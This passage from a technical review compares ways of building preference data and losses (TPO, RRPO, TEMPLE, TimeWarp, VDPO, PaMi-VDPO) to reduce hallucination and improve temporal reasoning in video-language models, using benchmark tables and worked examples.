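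| Input used to produce rejected answers | TVBench | VideoHallucer | Video-MME | MLVU | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Model before training) | 44.0 | 23.1 | 41.0 | 46.4 | |
| Intact video | 40.7 | 16.0 | 39.9 | 43.8 | −3.5 |
| Random shuffle | 43.0 | 23.3 | 41.8 | 46.3 | 0.0 |
| Mask | 44.0 | 26.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | +2.0 |
| Mask and global shuffle | 44.2 | 28.8 | 44.1 | 46.3 | +2.2 |
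| Mask and local shuffle | 44.6 | 28.2 | 44.6 | 49.4 | +3.1 |
| Mask and random shuffle | 45.8 | 32.9 | 44.3 | 47.9 | +4.1 |

Random shuffling alone did not change the average score. Masking alone added 2.0 points, and the two together added 4.1. On TVBench, the benchmark here that focuses on time, shuffling alone lowered the score by a point, masking alone left it unchanged, and the combination raised it by 1.8. Shuffling therefore seems to help only when the frames are also masked.

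This is probably because shuffling leaves every frame intact. The model can still answer many questions from one or two frames, and the method discards correct answers. Masking hides those frames and pushes the model to guess from language habits, which is the behaviour Sarkar and Etemad want to penalise. But much of the combined gain comes from VideoHallucer, where the score rose by 9.8 points. On the other three benchmarks, masking alone gained an average of 1.6 points, and masking with a random shuffle gained 2.2.

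If the six training sets differed in size, that may also explain some of the difference in their results. A disturbance that misleads the model more often yields more wrong answers to train on. In a separate test with LLaVA-Video, increasing the training set from 5,000 to 20,000 pairs raised the average gain from 1.0 to 1.9 points.

Training VideoChat2 on the mistakes it makes with intact video lowered its average by 3.5 points, and Sarkar and Etemad suspect that pairs built from such mistakes generalise poorly. Even the random shuffle gave a better result.

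The ranking of the shuffles changed on two other models. When combined with masking, local shuffling improved LLaVA-Video by 1.9 points, global shuffling by 1.4 and random shuffling by 0.9. The corresponding gains for LongVU were 2.5, 1.9 and 1.5. Because LLaVA-Video handles 64 frames and LongVU up to 100, Sarkar and Etemad conclude that random shuffling suits models that take few frames and local shuffling suits those that take many.

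Local shuffling, however, keeps the order of the chunks, so it mostly leaves long events in their correct sequence. It was still the best option for both LLaVA-Video and LongVU, even on TVBench, so the models probably didn't learn mainly the order of events from these pairs. Sarkar and Etemad did not test masks alone on either model, so the masks could account for most of the gain. *Beyond Entropy* also combines masking and shuffling, but applies each independently with a probability of one half, so about a quarter of its disturbed inputs should get both.

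### What decoding experiments add

Some methods use disturbed videos without any training. In contrastive decoding, the model scores each possible next word twice, once with the intact video $V$ and once with a disturbed version $V'$, and then combines the scores:

$$
s(w) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell(w\mid V) - \alpha\,\ell(w\mid V')
$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's raw score for the word $w$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast. Suppose the model scores "whisks" at 4.0 with the intact video and 2.0 with the disturbed one, and "pours" at 4.2 with both. With $\alpha = 0.5$, "whisks" rises to 5.0 and overtakes "pours", which stays at 4.2 because its score didn't depend on what the disturbance removed.

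These experiments let a researcher compare disturbances on the same model with little compute. They are only indirect evidence about training, because a disturbance that helps when subtracted at each word may not produce a good preference pair.

*SEASON* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes frames resemble one another instead of reordering them. At every layer of the image encoder, it mixes each frame's features with the average over all frames, giving the average a weight of 25% or 33%. Each frame keeps its own layout, but the differences over time fade. Across four temporal tests, this "homogenized" input had a higher average score than plain averaging, shuffling or reversal on both models, raising LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 54.2 to 61.4 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 56.3 to 62.0.

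Almost all of that advantage comes from one test, the action-sequence part of the VidHalluc benchmark. The table shows it separately from the average of the other three (TempCompass, TVBench and the temporal part of VideoHallucer).

| Disturbed input | LLaVA-OneVision, sequence | LLaVA-OneVision, other three | Qwen2.5-VL, sequence | Qwen2.5-VL, other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 54.5 | 59.0 | 55.4 |
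| Plain average | 72.7 | 55.7 | 74.7 | 53.2 |
| Shuffled | 52.3 | 55.9 | 68.5 | 56.8 |
| Reversed | 58.3 | 57.3 | 67.3 | 56.0 |
| Homogenized | 77.7 | 56.0 | 79.3 | 56.2 |

On the other three tests, reversal worked best for LLaVA-OneVision and shuffling for Qwen2.5-VL. The large gains on the sequence test may not depend on disturbing time. When Wu and colleagues added visual noise without changing the order, the two models still reached 75.7 and 77.0. The noise lowered LLaVA-OneVision's score on the temporal part of VideoHallucer by 0.5 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 4.5, while homogenizing raised them by 3.0 and 0.5. Homogenizing therefore seems to have some benefit specific to time, but much less than the headline averages suggest.

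A disturbance can also be confined to part of the picture. In *STEAR*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) intervene only when the model is uncertain about the next word. They select the 10% of image patches that receive the most attention at that point, restore them to the model's middle layers, and disturb the same patches over time for the contrast. They tested variants on LLaVA-Video-7B with EventHallusion, a benchmark of misleading or unusual events.

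| Variant | EventHallusion accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 47.43 |
| Disturbing the whole video | 50.12 |
| Disturbing whole frames | 52.57 |
| Homogenizing selected patches | 51.34 |
| Shuffling selected patches | 54.01 |
| Shuffling and homogenizing selected patches (full method) | 54.77 |

Shuffling selected patches beat disturbing the whole video by almost four points. Fan and colleagues argue that disturbing the whole video makes the input too different from anything the model is used to, and may not affect the evidence behind the doubtful word. On a set of VidHalluc questions about actions, the whole-video version again scored lowest, at 42.51% compared with 44.14% for the full method.

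Choosing the right patches made little difference. With randomly chosen patches, the method still scored 54.03% on EventHallusion, 0.74 points below the full version. That gap may be noise, because the unmodified model's score differs by about as much between two tables in the paper (46.70% and 47.43%). The benefit could come mainly from disturbing a small part of the video, wherever that part is.

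*Learning to Decode Against Compositional Hallucination in Video Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) instead varies the kind of disturbance. A small trained controller takes the video and question as input and picks from eight tools, including reversal, shuffling, blur and noise. A developer building preference data could similarly match the disturbance to the question, using clip reversal for questions about which event came first and frame reversal for questions about the direction of a movement.

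## Turning a perturbed video into a rejected response

After perturbing a video, the developer still has to produce a rejected response. A model that sees a scrambled video may still describe it correctly, or make errors unrelated to time. Some methods let the model answer from perturbed frames and then remove the bad pairs. Others rearrange a written account of the video, or leave the video unchanged and edit the correct answer.

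### Answers from missing frames

*Temporal Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes rejected responses by hiding the frames that hold the evidence. The method, TPO, comes from Stanford University and is separate from TEMPLE, although both papers have first authors named Li. TPO has five steps.

1. The developer picks a segment of the video, which may be the whole of it, and an image model called CogVLM2 captions the sampled frames.
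2. GPT-4o-mini, working only from the captions, writes a question about the segment. It can return "None" if the captions don't suit the type of question requested.
3. The video-language model that the developer wants to improve answers the question from the segment's frames. This is the chosen response.
4. The same model answers the same question from a worse set of frames. This is the rejected response.
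5. GPT-4o-mini compares each pair with the captions and filters out the bad ones.

The worse set of frames comes from either the rest of the video or only part of the segment. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Long-Form Video Understanding* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, matched each option to a type of question. The model saw everything except the relevant segment when the question was about a short segment, and a copy of the video with some stretches missing when it was about the whole video.

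Suppose the segment is the whisking, and the question asks what the cook whisks the egg with. The chosen response could be "the cook whisks the egg with a fork". Given only the cracking, pouring and folding, the model might answer "the cook uses a spatula", because one appears during the folding. If the question asks how the cook makes the omelette, the chosen response could list all four steps, while a model given only a few frames might write "the cook cracks an egg and cooks it in a pan".

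One of these rejected responses names the wrong object and the other is true but incomplete, so neither gets the order of events wrong. In a published example similar to the first, a model without the right frames was asked for the quote below a mural and read out words from somewhere else in the video. TPO therefore mainly trains a model to find the relevant moment, which is useful but different from putting moments in order. Only 8.7% of the questions for LongVA, the first model the team trained, concerned temporal reasoning, compared with 18.0% for extracting information and 14.9% for reasoning about objects.

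The filter uses GPT-4o-mini to check three things about each pair: whether the chosen response is better than the rejected one; whether the question or the chosen response conflicts with the captions, or the question has another valid answer; and whether the chosen response is correct. The first check allows the answer "equally", which should catch many false rejections. But the rejected response only has to be worse, not wrong, so "the cook cracks an egg and cooks it in a pan" would pass. GPT-4o-mini also gets only captions of single frames, not the video, so it may miss an error about motion that no single frame shows.

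Even so, filtering the pairs more than doubled LongVA's average gain on three general benchmarks, from 1.2 points to 2.8. Li and colleagues do not report how many pairs the filter removed or whether the two training sets were the same size.

An even mix of irrelevant and incomplete frames also worked better than either kind alone. The two versions of the paper seem to swap the labels on the two single-kind results, but this hardly matters because their scores differ by at most 0.2 points.

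### Keeping only wrong answers, and rewriting the long ones

Sarkar and Etemad's method, RRPO, takes questions with existing correct answers from eight video datasets in VideoChat-IT, a public collection, and uses those answers as the chosen responses. The developer then only has to generate the rejected responses, by running the model on masked and shuffled frames and keeping its wrong answers.

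For multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, a simple text match shows whether an answer is wrong. For open-ended questions, GPT-4o-mini compares the model's answer with the existing one and returns "Correct", "Wrong" or "Undecided". Under its prompt, a partial answer is acceptable if the existing answer confirms everything in it. "The cook cracks an egg and cooks it in a pan" should therefore count as correct, and RRPO's pipeline would discard it. TPO could use it as a rejected response, since TPO can penalise omissions as well as errors, and RRPO is designed to penalise only errors.

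This check can also produce false rejections, because GPT-4o-mini compares the response only with the existing answer. If that answer says "the cook makes an omelette" and the model correctly adds that she sprinkles chives on it, GPT-4o-mini may mark the addition as wrong because the answer doesn't mention chives. The risk is lower when the existing answers are detailed.

Another problem is that a long wrong answer usually differs from the correct one in wording throughout, even if it contains only one mistake. Sarkar and Etemad deal with this in two further turns with GPT-4o-mini, which first lists the key differences between a sentence from the correct answer and one from the model's answer. It then rewrites the correct sentence to include those differences, and the rewritten text becomes the rejected response.

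The table shows how this could work for the omelette. All three texts are illustrations.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Existing answer (chosen) | The cook cracks an egg, whisks it in a bowl, pours it into a pan and folds the omelette. |
| Model's answer from masked, shuffled frames | Someone is preparing breakfast. They crack an egg into a pan, whisk it there and fold it over. |
| Rewritten answer (rejected) | The cook cracks an egg into a pan, whisks it there and folds the omelette. |

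The rewriting removes irrelevant differences such as "someone" and "breakfast", leaving only where the whisking takes place and the missing pouring step. RRPO's loss, which later sections cover, depends on this close match because it scores only the phrases that differ.

The rewriting may also remove errors in the order of events. Following the prompt, GPT-4o-mini compares sentences and looks for differences in objects, actions and attributes. If the correct answer describes the omelette in four sentences and the model writes the same four in the wrong order, each sentence has an exact match, and GPT-4o-mini could report no difference. Order errors are more likely to survive when one sentence contains the whole sequence, as in the table.

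Finally, the pipeline removes repeated pairs of correct and incorrect concepts. Sarkar and Etemad built a separate set for each of their three models, since each model makes its own mistakes. Each set contains 21,000 to 25,000 samples, with 14,000 to 18,000 unique pairs. A "concept" can be an action, an object, an attribute or a relation, and the paper does not report how many concern time. Masks hide parts of objects as well as evidence about movement, so a large share of the errors may be visual rather than temporal.

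### Reordering written captions

In TEMPLE, Li and colleagues alter captions instead of frames. The model first describes the video one clip at a time. At each step it receives four keyframes from two consecutive clips and captions the later clip, using the earlier one as context.

The model then merges the clip captions, in their true order, into one description of the video, which becomes the chosen response. For the rejected response, Li and colleagues drop, shuffle or reverse the clip captions and ask the model to merge the altered list. The same model writes both descriptions from the same material, so they should be similar in style.

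Suppose the model captions the four omelette clips as follows:

- A: The cook cracks an egg into a bowl.
- B: She whisks the egg with a fork.
- C: She pours the whisked egg into a pan.
- D: She folds the omelette.

Merging these in order gives a correct description. If the developer swaps B and C, the merged text could be "The cook cracks an egg into a bowl and pours the whisked egg into a pan. She then whisks the egg with a fork and folds the omelette." The order is wrong, as intended, but the text also contradicts itself because the cook pours a whisked egg before whisking it.

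That contradiction arises because the model had just seen the whisking when it captioned clip C, so it described the egg as whisked. Captions written this way carry traces of their original order, and shuffling can leave words such as "then", "again" or "the same bowl" where they make no sense. A model in training could learn to reject such texts for their incoherence without using the video. Captioning each clip separately would leave fewer traces, but the captions would probably be less accurate.

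The merging step can fail in the opposite direction too. A model that has learned the usual order of cooking steps may restore it, which makes the rejected response as correct as the chosen one. Li and colleagues don't describe a filter to remove such pairs. The risk is lower for a travel montage, which has no usual order.

Both descriptions also contain any mistakes from the clip captions. If the model wrongly reports salt in clip B, both descriptions mention salt. This barely affects the preference between them, but the chosen response is still partly false.

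If dropping captions leaves only A and D, the rejected response could be "The cook cracks an egg into a bowl and folds the omelette", which is true and in the right order but much shorter than the chosen one. TEMPLE has 6,385 pairs per difficulty level, or about three for each of its 2,195 videos, which would fit one pair per operation. If so, about a third of the pairs train the model for completeness more than order.

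### Answering from rearranged scene annotations

Vani and colleagues apply the same idea to questions that GPT-4o-mini writes from FineVideo's scene descriptions. In the main version of TimeWarp, which they call "explicit", the chosen responses are GPT-4o-mini's answers from the descriptions in their true order. They then shuffle or reverse the scenes, and GPT-4o-mini answers the same questions from the rearranged descriptions to produce the rejected responses. Each scene stays intact, so the new sequence still reads like a plausible video.

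For the omelette, the question could be "What does the cook do right after whisking the egg?" From the true order, GPT-4o-mini would answer "she pours it into a pan". If pouring and whisking swap places, it would answer "she folds the omelette". This made-up pair is cleaner than the one from TEMPLE because the answers are short and neither contradicts itself. The rejected answer is correct for the rearranged video, so the developer knows why it is wrong for the original.

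The dataset from Vani and colleagues has 2,617 shuffled and 2,394 reversed videos, or 5,011 in all. Three questions for each video would give 15,033 pairs, close to the 15,000 they report. A table in the paper lists 30,000 question-answer pairs, which may count the chosen and rejected answers separately.

GPT-4o-mini answers the question separately for each version of the video, so nothing keeps the wording of the two answers similar. In one published example, the question is what appears at the beginning of a video about a supposed UFO. The chosen answer names the title card in 29 words. The rejected answer describes several blurry images before it reaches the title card, takes about 60 words, and contains a grammatical error and a misspelling. A model could tell the two answers apart by length or writing quality.

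The "implicit" version of TimeWarp adapts STIC, a method for still images, and doesn't rearrange anything. The chosen response is the answer that the model being trained gives to a question about time. To get a rejected response, Vani and colleagues either add misleading elements to the prompt or degrade the frames by lowering their resolution or distorting their colours.

A misleading prompt can target time directly. For example, a prompt that falsely says the cook pours the egg before whisking it could lead the model to write "after pouring the egg into the pan, the cook whisks it". Degraded frames are less obviously suited to this, because distorted colours might make the model call the egg green but leave the order of events fully visible. If the model still answers a question about order correctly, its answer becomes a false rejection, and Vani and colleagues mention no filter for these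 either.

### Editing the correct answer instead

In *Factorized Learning for Temporally Grounded Video-Language Models*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2025) object to using answers to degraded video as rejected responses. They argue that, in practice, a model given worse input can still produce an answer as good as the chosen one, or better. Developers then need to filter the pairs, which takes extra models and human intervention and still doesn't guarantee quality. Even when the answer is worse, developers may not know what is wrong with it.

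The evidence above partly supports this objection. TPO's filter accounted for more than half of LongVA's gain, so the unfiltered pairs must have been quite noisy. RRPO needs a check because models often answer correctly from damaged frames. The objection applies less to TimeWarp's explicit version, where the developer knows which scenes have moved and can work out the correct answer to each question.

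Zeng and colleagues leave the video intact and put errors into the chosen response. Their model first identifies the time intervals that contain relevant evidence, then answers in text that refers to those intervals. The developer can therefore change both the time given for each event and what the text says about it. The method is called "factorized" because it treats these as separate factors, each with several kinds of error.

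The following edits are illustrations of this approach, not examples from the paper.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Chosen | The cook whisks the egg from 5 to 25 seconds and pours it from 26 to 32 seconds. |
| Wrong time | The cook whisks the egg from 40 to 60 seconds and pours it from 26 to 32 seconds. |
| Wrong event | The cook fries the egg from 5 to 25 seconds and pours it from 26 to 32 seconds. |

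Each rejected response is the same length as the chosen one and differs from it in one known way. If the original answer and its timestamps are correct, the developer does not need a model to produce the mistake or a judge to find it.

*ELV-Halluc* (2025), a study of hallucination in long videos, takes a related approach and swaps details between segments. For the omelette, the developer could change "she whisks the egg with a fork and folds the omelette with a spatula" into "she whisks the egg with a spatula and folds the omelette with a fork". Both tools appear in the video, so to reject the second sentence, a model has to connect each tool with the right moment. The swap trains that connection but not the order of the two events.

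Edited responses also have weaknesses. An edit may leave the text true. If the cook heats the pan while she whisks, "she heats the pan and whisks the egg" is just as true with the two actions reversed. An edit can also produce a sentence that no model would write, such as "she folds the omelette and then cracks the egg", and training a model to avoid a mistake it never makes probably does little good. Answers generated from perturbed video tend to contain mistakes the model could make.

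### Cost, outside models and control over wording

The methods differ in what they need and in how closely the two responses match.

| Method | Outside models used to write or check text | Check on the finished pair | Match in length and style |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | CogVLM2, GPT-4o-mini | Comparison with frame captions | Weak |
| RRPO | GPT-4o-mini | Comparison with the existing answer | Close for rewritten answers |
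| TEMPLE | None | None described | Fair for reordering, weak for dropping |
| TimeWarp, explicit | GPT-4o-mini | None described | Variable |
| TimeWarp, implicit | None described for the answers | None described | Variable |
| Edited responses | Depends on who makes the edits | Less necessary, if the original is right | Close |

TEMPLE needs roughly 25 model calls to make 12 pairs from a video of 12 clips: about 12 to caption the clips, one to write the correct description, and 12 to write rejected descriptions, one for each combination of three operations and four difficulty levels. This count assumes the developer reuses the correct description. Only the captioning calls involve images. In TPO, a question about a whole video can require captions for up to 32 frames, then one call to write the question, two to answer it from video, and at least one to filter the pair. Several questions can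 share the captions, which reduces the number of calls per question.

RRPO needs only one answer from video per question, plus up to three text calls for a long answer of one sentence. It discards every correct answer, so a developer with a better model has to try more questions. Sarkar and Etemad do not report how many answers they discarded. TimeWarp's explicit version probably needs the least compute because it never runs a video model, but it requires a dataset that already has scene descriptions.

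Methods that use the model's own answers also need new pairs for each new model. Li and colleagues tested whether TEMPLE pairs from one model could be used to train another. When Qwen2-VL-2B was trained on pairs from the 7B version, it did worse on all three benchmarks than with SFT alone. Pairs from the 2B model gave the 7B model most of the gain on Vinoground that its own pairs gave, but it did slightly worse than SFT on MLVU, a benchmark of long videos. A developer might therefore save money by generating pairs with a smaller model, with some loss in performance. These results also give some reason to expect less from TimeWarp's explicit pairs and from edited responses, since neither reflects how the model being trained tends to respond, although no direct comparison has settled this.

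Wording matters because DPO compares the probabilities of whole responses. If the chosen response is usually longer, the model can lower its loss by learning to write more. TPO's published examples have this length difference. The chosen answer to the mural question has 60 words and the rejected one has 15. In another pair, about an exercise routine, the chosen answer has almost 90 words and the rejected one about 60. Some of the extra words describe the man's clothes and physique, which the question didn't ask about.

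The UFO example from TimeWarp has the opposite pattern, with a rejected answer twice as long as the chosen one. A few examples can't establish whether chosen or rejected answers are longer overall in either dataset, but they do show that the methods don't control length. A developer can reduce the problem by discarding pairs whose lengths differ by more than, say, a fifth, or by adding a rewriting step like RRPO's. For order errors, the rewriting prompt should specify a comparison of whole answers instead of single sentences and explicitly include the order of events.

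### Checks on a sample of pairs

Before training, a developer can draw about 100 pairs at random and have a person watch the intact videos and judge whether each response is true. The chosen response should be true and the rejected one false. The reviewer should see the two responses in random order, without labels, because someone who knows which response is "rejected" will tend to find fault with it. If the rejected response turns out to be true in 10 of the 100 pairs, the rate of these false rejections in the full dataset is probably between 5% and 18%. If there are none in the sample, the rate is probably below 4%.

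For each valid pair, the reviewer also notes what makes the rejected response wrong: order, direction, duration, count, an object, or merely an omission. These notes show what a model will learn from the dataset. If 70 of the 100 errors concern objects, the dataset may reduce hallucination in general but is poorly suited to teaching order. The developer should also record the perturbation behind each pair, since one operation may produce most of the bad pairs.

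The next check tests whether the text alone gives away the correct response. A text-only language model is given the question and both responses in random order and asked to pick the correct one. On 100 pairs, random guessing would get 40 to 60 right about 95% of the time, so a score of 75 means that many pairs can be solved without the video. Some of these will be easy to guess from general knowledge, and others will contain contradictions or clumsy phrasing. The developer can read the pairs the model got right to see which problem is more common.

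The developer can find some cues without a language model by counting how often the chosen response is the longer one, and how often the rejected one repeats phrases or uses hedges such as "it appears". These counts take little enough compute to run on the full dataset. If the chosen response is longer in 80% of pairs, the lengths need balancing before training.

In methods that reorder scenes or captions, the reviewer can also check that the rejected response is true of the rearranged sequence. If it is false for both the original and the rearranged version, the language model probably introduced another error, and the pair no longer differs only in order.

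If a pipeline filters its pairs, the developer should also sample the discarded ones. A judge that works from frame captions may throw out valid pairs about motion because the captions can't confirm the chosen response. The remaining pairs would look clean, but the dataset would have lost many of the examples that depend most on time.

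## Using the perturbed video itself as the rejected input

A model trained on text pairs can lower its loss without using the video, by learning to avoid clumsy phrasing or an implausible order of events. Holding the response fixed and changing the video prevents this, because both sides of the pair then have the same wording.

### Preference training without the pictures

Evidence of the problem came from work on still images. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small image-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once with every image removed. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 scores answers about images from 0 to 6, the model trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better. *mDPO* calls this "unconditional preference": the model learns which response to prefer regardless of the image.

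Their remedy adds two terms to the ordinary DPO loss. The first compares the chosen response's likelihood given the original image with its likelihood given a rejected image, a small random crop of the original. The second is an "anchor", which penalises the model if the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Ordinary DPO allows this because the gap between the two responses can widen even as both become less likely.

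The table shows the results for Bunny. The last column gives the percentage of responses that mention an object that isn't in the image, as measured on a second test, Object HalBench.

| Training | MMHalBench score | Responses with a false object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| DPO and image term | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| DPO, image term and anchor | 2.96 | 27.0 |

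The image term helps more than the anchor, and combining them helps more than the sum of their separate effects. The largest improvement was on questions with a false premise about the image, where the score was 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO, though that category seems to contain only a dozen questions. Some of the reduction in hallucination may come from describing less of the image, since the share of real objects that Bunny mentioned on a third benchmark fell from 75.6% to 67.4%.

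The choice of rejected image also affected the results. When an unrelated image replaced the crop, 40.7% of responses on Object HalBench contained a false object, compared with 27.0% with the crop. As with the unrecognisable videos in *PaMi-VDPO*, the model learns less from a rejected input that is easy to distinguish from the original.

### One response, two videos

*PaMi-VDPO* applies the image term to video and uses it alone, without the ordinary DPO term. It calls this basic version VDPO. For a question $x$, a response $y$, the intact video $V$ and a perturbed video $V'$, the loss is

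$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y\mid V)-\rho(y\mid V')]\big),\qquad \rho(y\mid V)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid V,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid V,x)}
$$

The two log-ratios measure how much more likely the response is under the trained model than under the reference model, one given the intact video and the other given the perturbed video. The constant $\beta$ has the same role as in ordinary DPO.

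Suppose the response is "the cook whisks the egg and then pours it into a pan", and $V'$ swaps the whisking and pouring clips. The reference model gives the response a log-probability of −12 with the intact video and −13 with the swapped one. After some training, the model's log-probabilities are −11 and −16. The log-ratios are then +1 and −3, the margin is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.51. The reference model's one-unit gap in favor of the intact video does not lower the loss, because the log-ratios subtract it out.

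If the model instead learns that whisking usually comes before pouring, the response becomes more likely with both videos. If both log-probabilities rise by 2, the margin stays the same, so a preference based only on language does not lower the loss.

The response comes from ordinary SFT data, and software perturbs the video during training, so the developer doesn't need a person or another model to write or judge rejected responses. But the loss still depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If they fall to −2 and −6, the margin is again 0.4, even though the correct response has become less likely with the intact video. An anchor like the one in mDPO would penalise that drop. The model can also lower the loss by detecting the edit to the video.

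### A term that no longer cancels

The derivation of DPO doesn't fully apply to VDPO, although the two methods look alike. In DPO, the part of the reward that depends only on the input, $\beta\log Z(V,x)$, cancels because both responses are to the same video. VDPO compares one response under two videos, so the difference between the rewards still contains $\beta\log Z(V,x)-\beta\log Z(V',x)$, which VDPO leaves out.

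Two papers on image models raise this objection. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the missing quantity doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, so omitting it changes how strongly each pair affects the model but not the direction of that effect. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) describes the quantity as an uncontrollable offset that varies between training examples and limits performance. Neither argument means that VDPO can't work, and mDPO's image term, which has the same flaw, accounted for much of that method's gain. But the objection weakens any claim that the loss inherits DPO's theoretical guarantees.

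A developer who knows the correct response to the perturbed video can largely avoid the problem by making two ordinary DPO pairs, one for each video. In the omelette example, the preferred answer to "what comes right after whisking?" is "pouring" for the intact video and "folding" for the swapped one. Each pair has a single video, so $Z$ cancels. The model also has to change its answer when the order changes, which is a stricter requirement than making the old answer less likely. Rearranged scene annotations, as in TimeWarp, provide the second answer with little extra work.

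### Weighting several perturbed videos

VDPO's other weakness is false rejection, because one perturbation can't suit every question. *PaMi-VDPO* therefore makes several perturbed videos, $V'_1$ to $V'_N$, and gives more weight to those that change the model's output most:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PaMi}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\rho(y\mid V)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,\rho(y\mid V'_i)\Big]\Big),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{d_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{d_j}}
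$$

The formula for the weights $\alpha_i$ is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. The number $d_i$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's output probabilities given the intact video, $P$, and given the perturbed one, $Q_i$:

$$
d_i=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M_i)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\,\|\,M_i),\qquad M_i=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q_i)
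$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The Jensen-Shannon version compares each set with the average of the two. It is zero when the two sets are identical and reaches its maximum when they have no outcome in common.

Suppose the question is about the colour of the pan, $V'_1$ is the shuffled omelette video, and $V'_2$ shows the same cook slicing bread. The shuffle barely changes the output, so its divergence is 0.1, while the bread clip's is 0.6. Since $e^{0.1}$ is about 1.11 and $e^{0.6}$ about 1.82, the weights are 0.38 and 0.62.

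If the model treats the shuffled video exactly like the intact one, then $\rho(y\mid V'_1)=\rho(y\mid V)$, and the expression in the outer brackets simplifies to $0.62\,[\rho(y\mid V)-\rho(y\mid V'_2)]$. In this case, the false rejection only shrinks the margin. It does harm when the model reacts slightly differently to the two videos, because training can widen that difference.

The weights reduce this harm but don't remove it. *PaMi-VDPO* doesn't specify how to combine the divergences at different tokens or which logarithm to use. If the code averages over tokens and uses natural logarithms, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69. With two candidates, the most unequal weights possible are then one third and two thirds, so even an obvious false rejection gets a third of the weight. A diagram in the paper shows weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which would require the divergences to differ by 1.39.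 Either those numbers are only illustrative or the code sums over tokens, in which case longer responses could produce more unequal weights.

The method also has trouble with models that are bad at reading order. If the question is what comes right after whisking, the shuffled video is a good negative. But a model that ignores order will give nearly the same output for it as for the original. The divergence is then low, so the method gives most of the weight to the bread clip, even though the model most needs to learn from the shuffled video.

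Still, the weighting improved the scores in the paper's own comparison, which measured changes from the untrained LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

| Rejected videos | Change on VideoHallucer | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| One | +2.6 | −1.1 |
| Two, more weight on the smaller divergence | +3.8 | −0.7 |
| Two, equal weights | +4.6 | +0.4 |
| Two, more weight on the larger divergence | +5.3 | +1.2 |

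Most of the improvement over plain VDPO comes from adding a second video. The weights add another 0.7 points on VideoHallucer and 0.8 on the general tests. Measuring the change in the encoder's picture features, which doesn't depend on the question, gave a smaller gain of 3.7 points on VideoHallucer.

The softmax also helps explain why one temporal and one visual perturbation work better together than two of the same kind. For the pan question, shuffling and reversal are both false rejections, but their weights must add up to one, so the method can't discount both. Adding a third and fourth candidate raised the score by only another 0.3 points, and each one requires the model and its reference to process another video.

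### How it compares with SFT and ordinary DPO

In the main experiment, the researchers trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B in four ways on the same set of about 10,000 SFT examples, using eight frames per video in training and 32 in testing. PaMi-VDPO used a shuffled video and a clip from the same long video, or a crop if no such clip was available. For ordinary DPO, the researchers generated responses from perturbed videos and had GPT-4o score them.

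VideoHallucer pairs each basic question with one about something false or absent, and its overall score counts only pairs in which both answers are right. The general score is the same three-benchmark average as before.

| Training | Basic questions | Hallucination questions | VideoHallucer overall | EventHallusion average | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 60.8 | 48.5 | 47.3 | 67.0 |
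| SFT | 85.1 | 61.1 | 50.1 | 48.4 | 68.0 |
| DPO | 81.9 | 66.2 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 67.6 |
| VDPO | 75.5 | 67.9 | 51.1 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| PaMi-VDPO | 82.8 | 69.9 | 53.8 | 53.2 | 68.2 |

PaMi-VDPO scored highest on both hallucination benchmarks and on the general tests, while plain VDPO lowered the general score. (A chart elsewhere in the paper gives VDPO with random perturbations a gain of 3.5 on VideoHallucer, compared with 2.6 in the table.)

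Plain VDPO made the model better at denying false claims but worse at confirming true ones, lowering its accuracy on basic questions by 8.6 points. A model that just answered "no" more often would show the same pattern. With PaMi-VDPO, accuracy on basic questions fell by only 1.3 points and accuracy on hallucination questions rose by 9.1, so a bias towards "no" can explain much less of its gain.

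The general scores show little sign of better temporal understanding. SFT on the same examples raised them by 1.0, almost as much as PaMi-VDPO did. On TempCompass, the only one of the three benchmarks devoted to time, SFT scored 66.2 and PaMi-VDPO scored 66.4. PaMi-VDPO's clear advantage is in resisting false claims, many of which concern objects or details rather than the order of events.

The comparison with DPO also varies more than whether the video or the text is rejected. VDPO's responses come from the dataset, while DPO's chosen responses come from the model itself, so the correct answers may differ in quality. When both methods used LLaVA-Hound's preference data, the gap on VideoHallucer narrowed to 1.3 points, and DPO scored 0.1 points higher on the general tests. On another model, LongVA-7B, PaMi-VDPO beat DPO by 2.8 points on VideoHallucer and 1.9 on the general tests.

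### Adding questions with misleading text

*Investigating and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Temporal Inconsistency* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps ordinary DPO and adds more comparisons. Its loss, PanoDPO, addresses two shortcuts a model may take: answering from what usually happens, or relying on a false description of the video in the prompt. PanoDPO sums three equally weighted losses, each with the same form as DPO.

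| Comparison | Made more likely | Made less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Chosen response, given the intact video and plain question | Rejected response, given the same input |
| Video | Chosen response, given the intact video | Chosen response, given a perturbed video |
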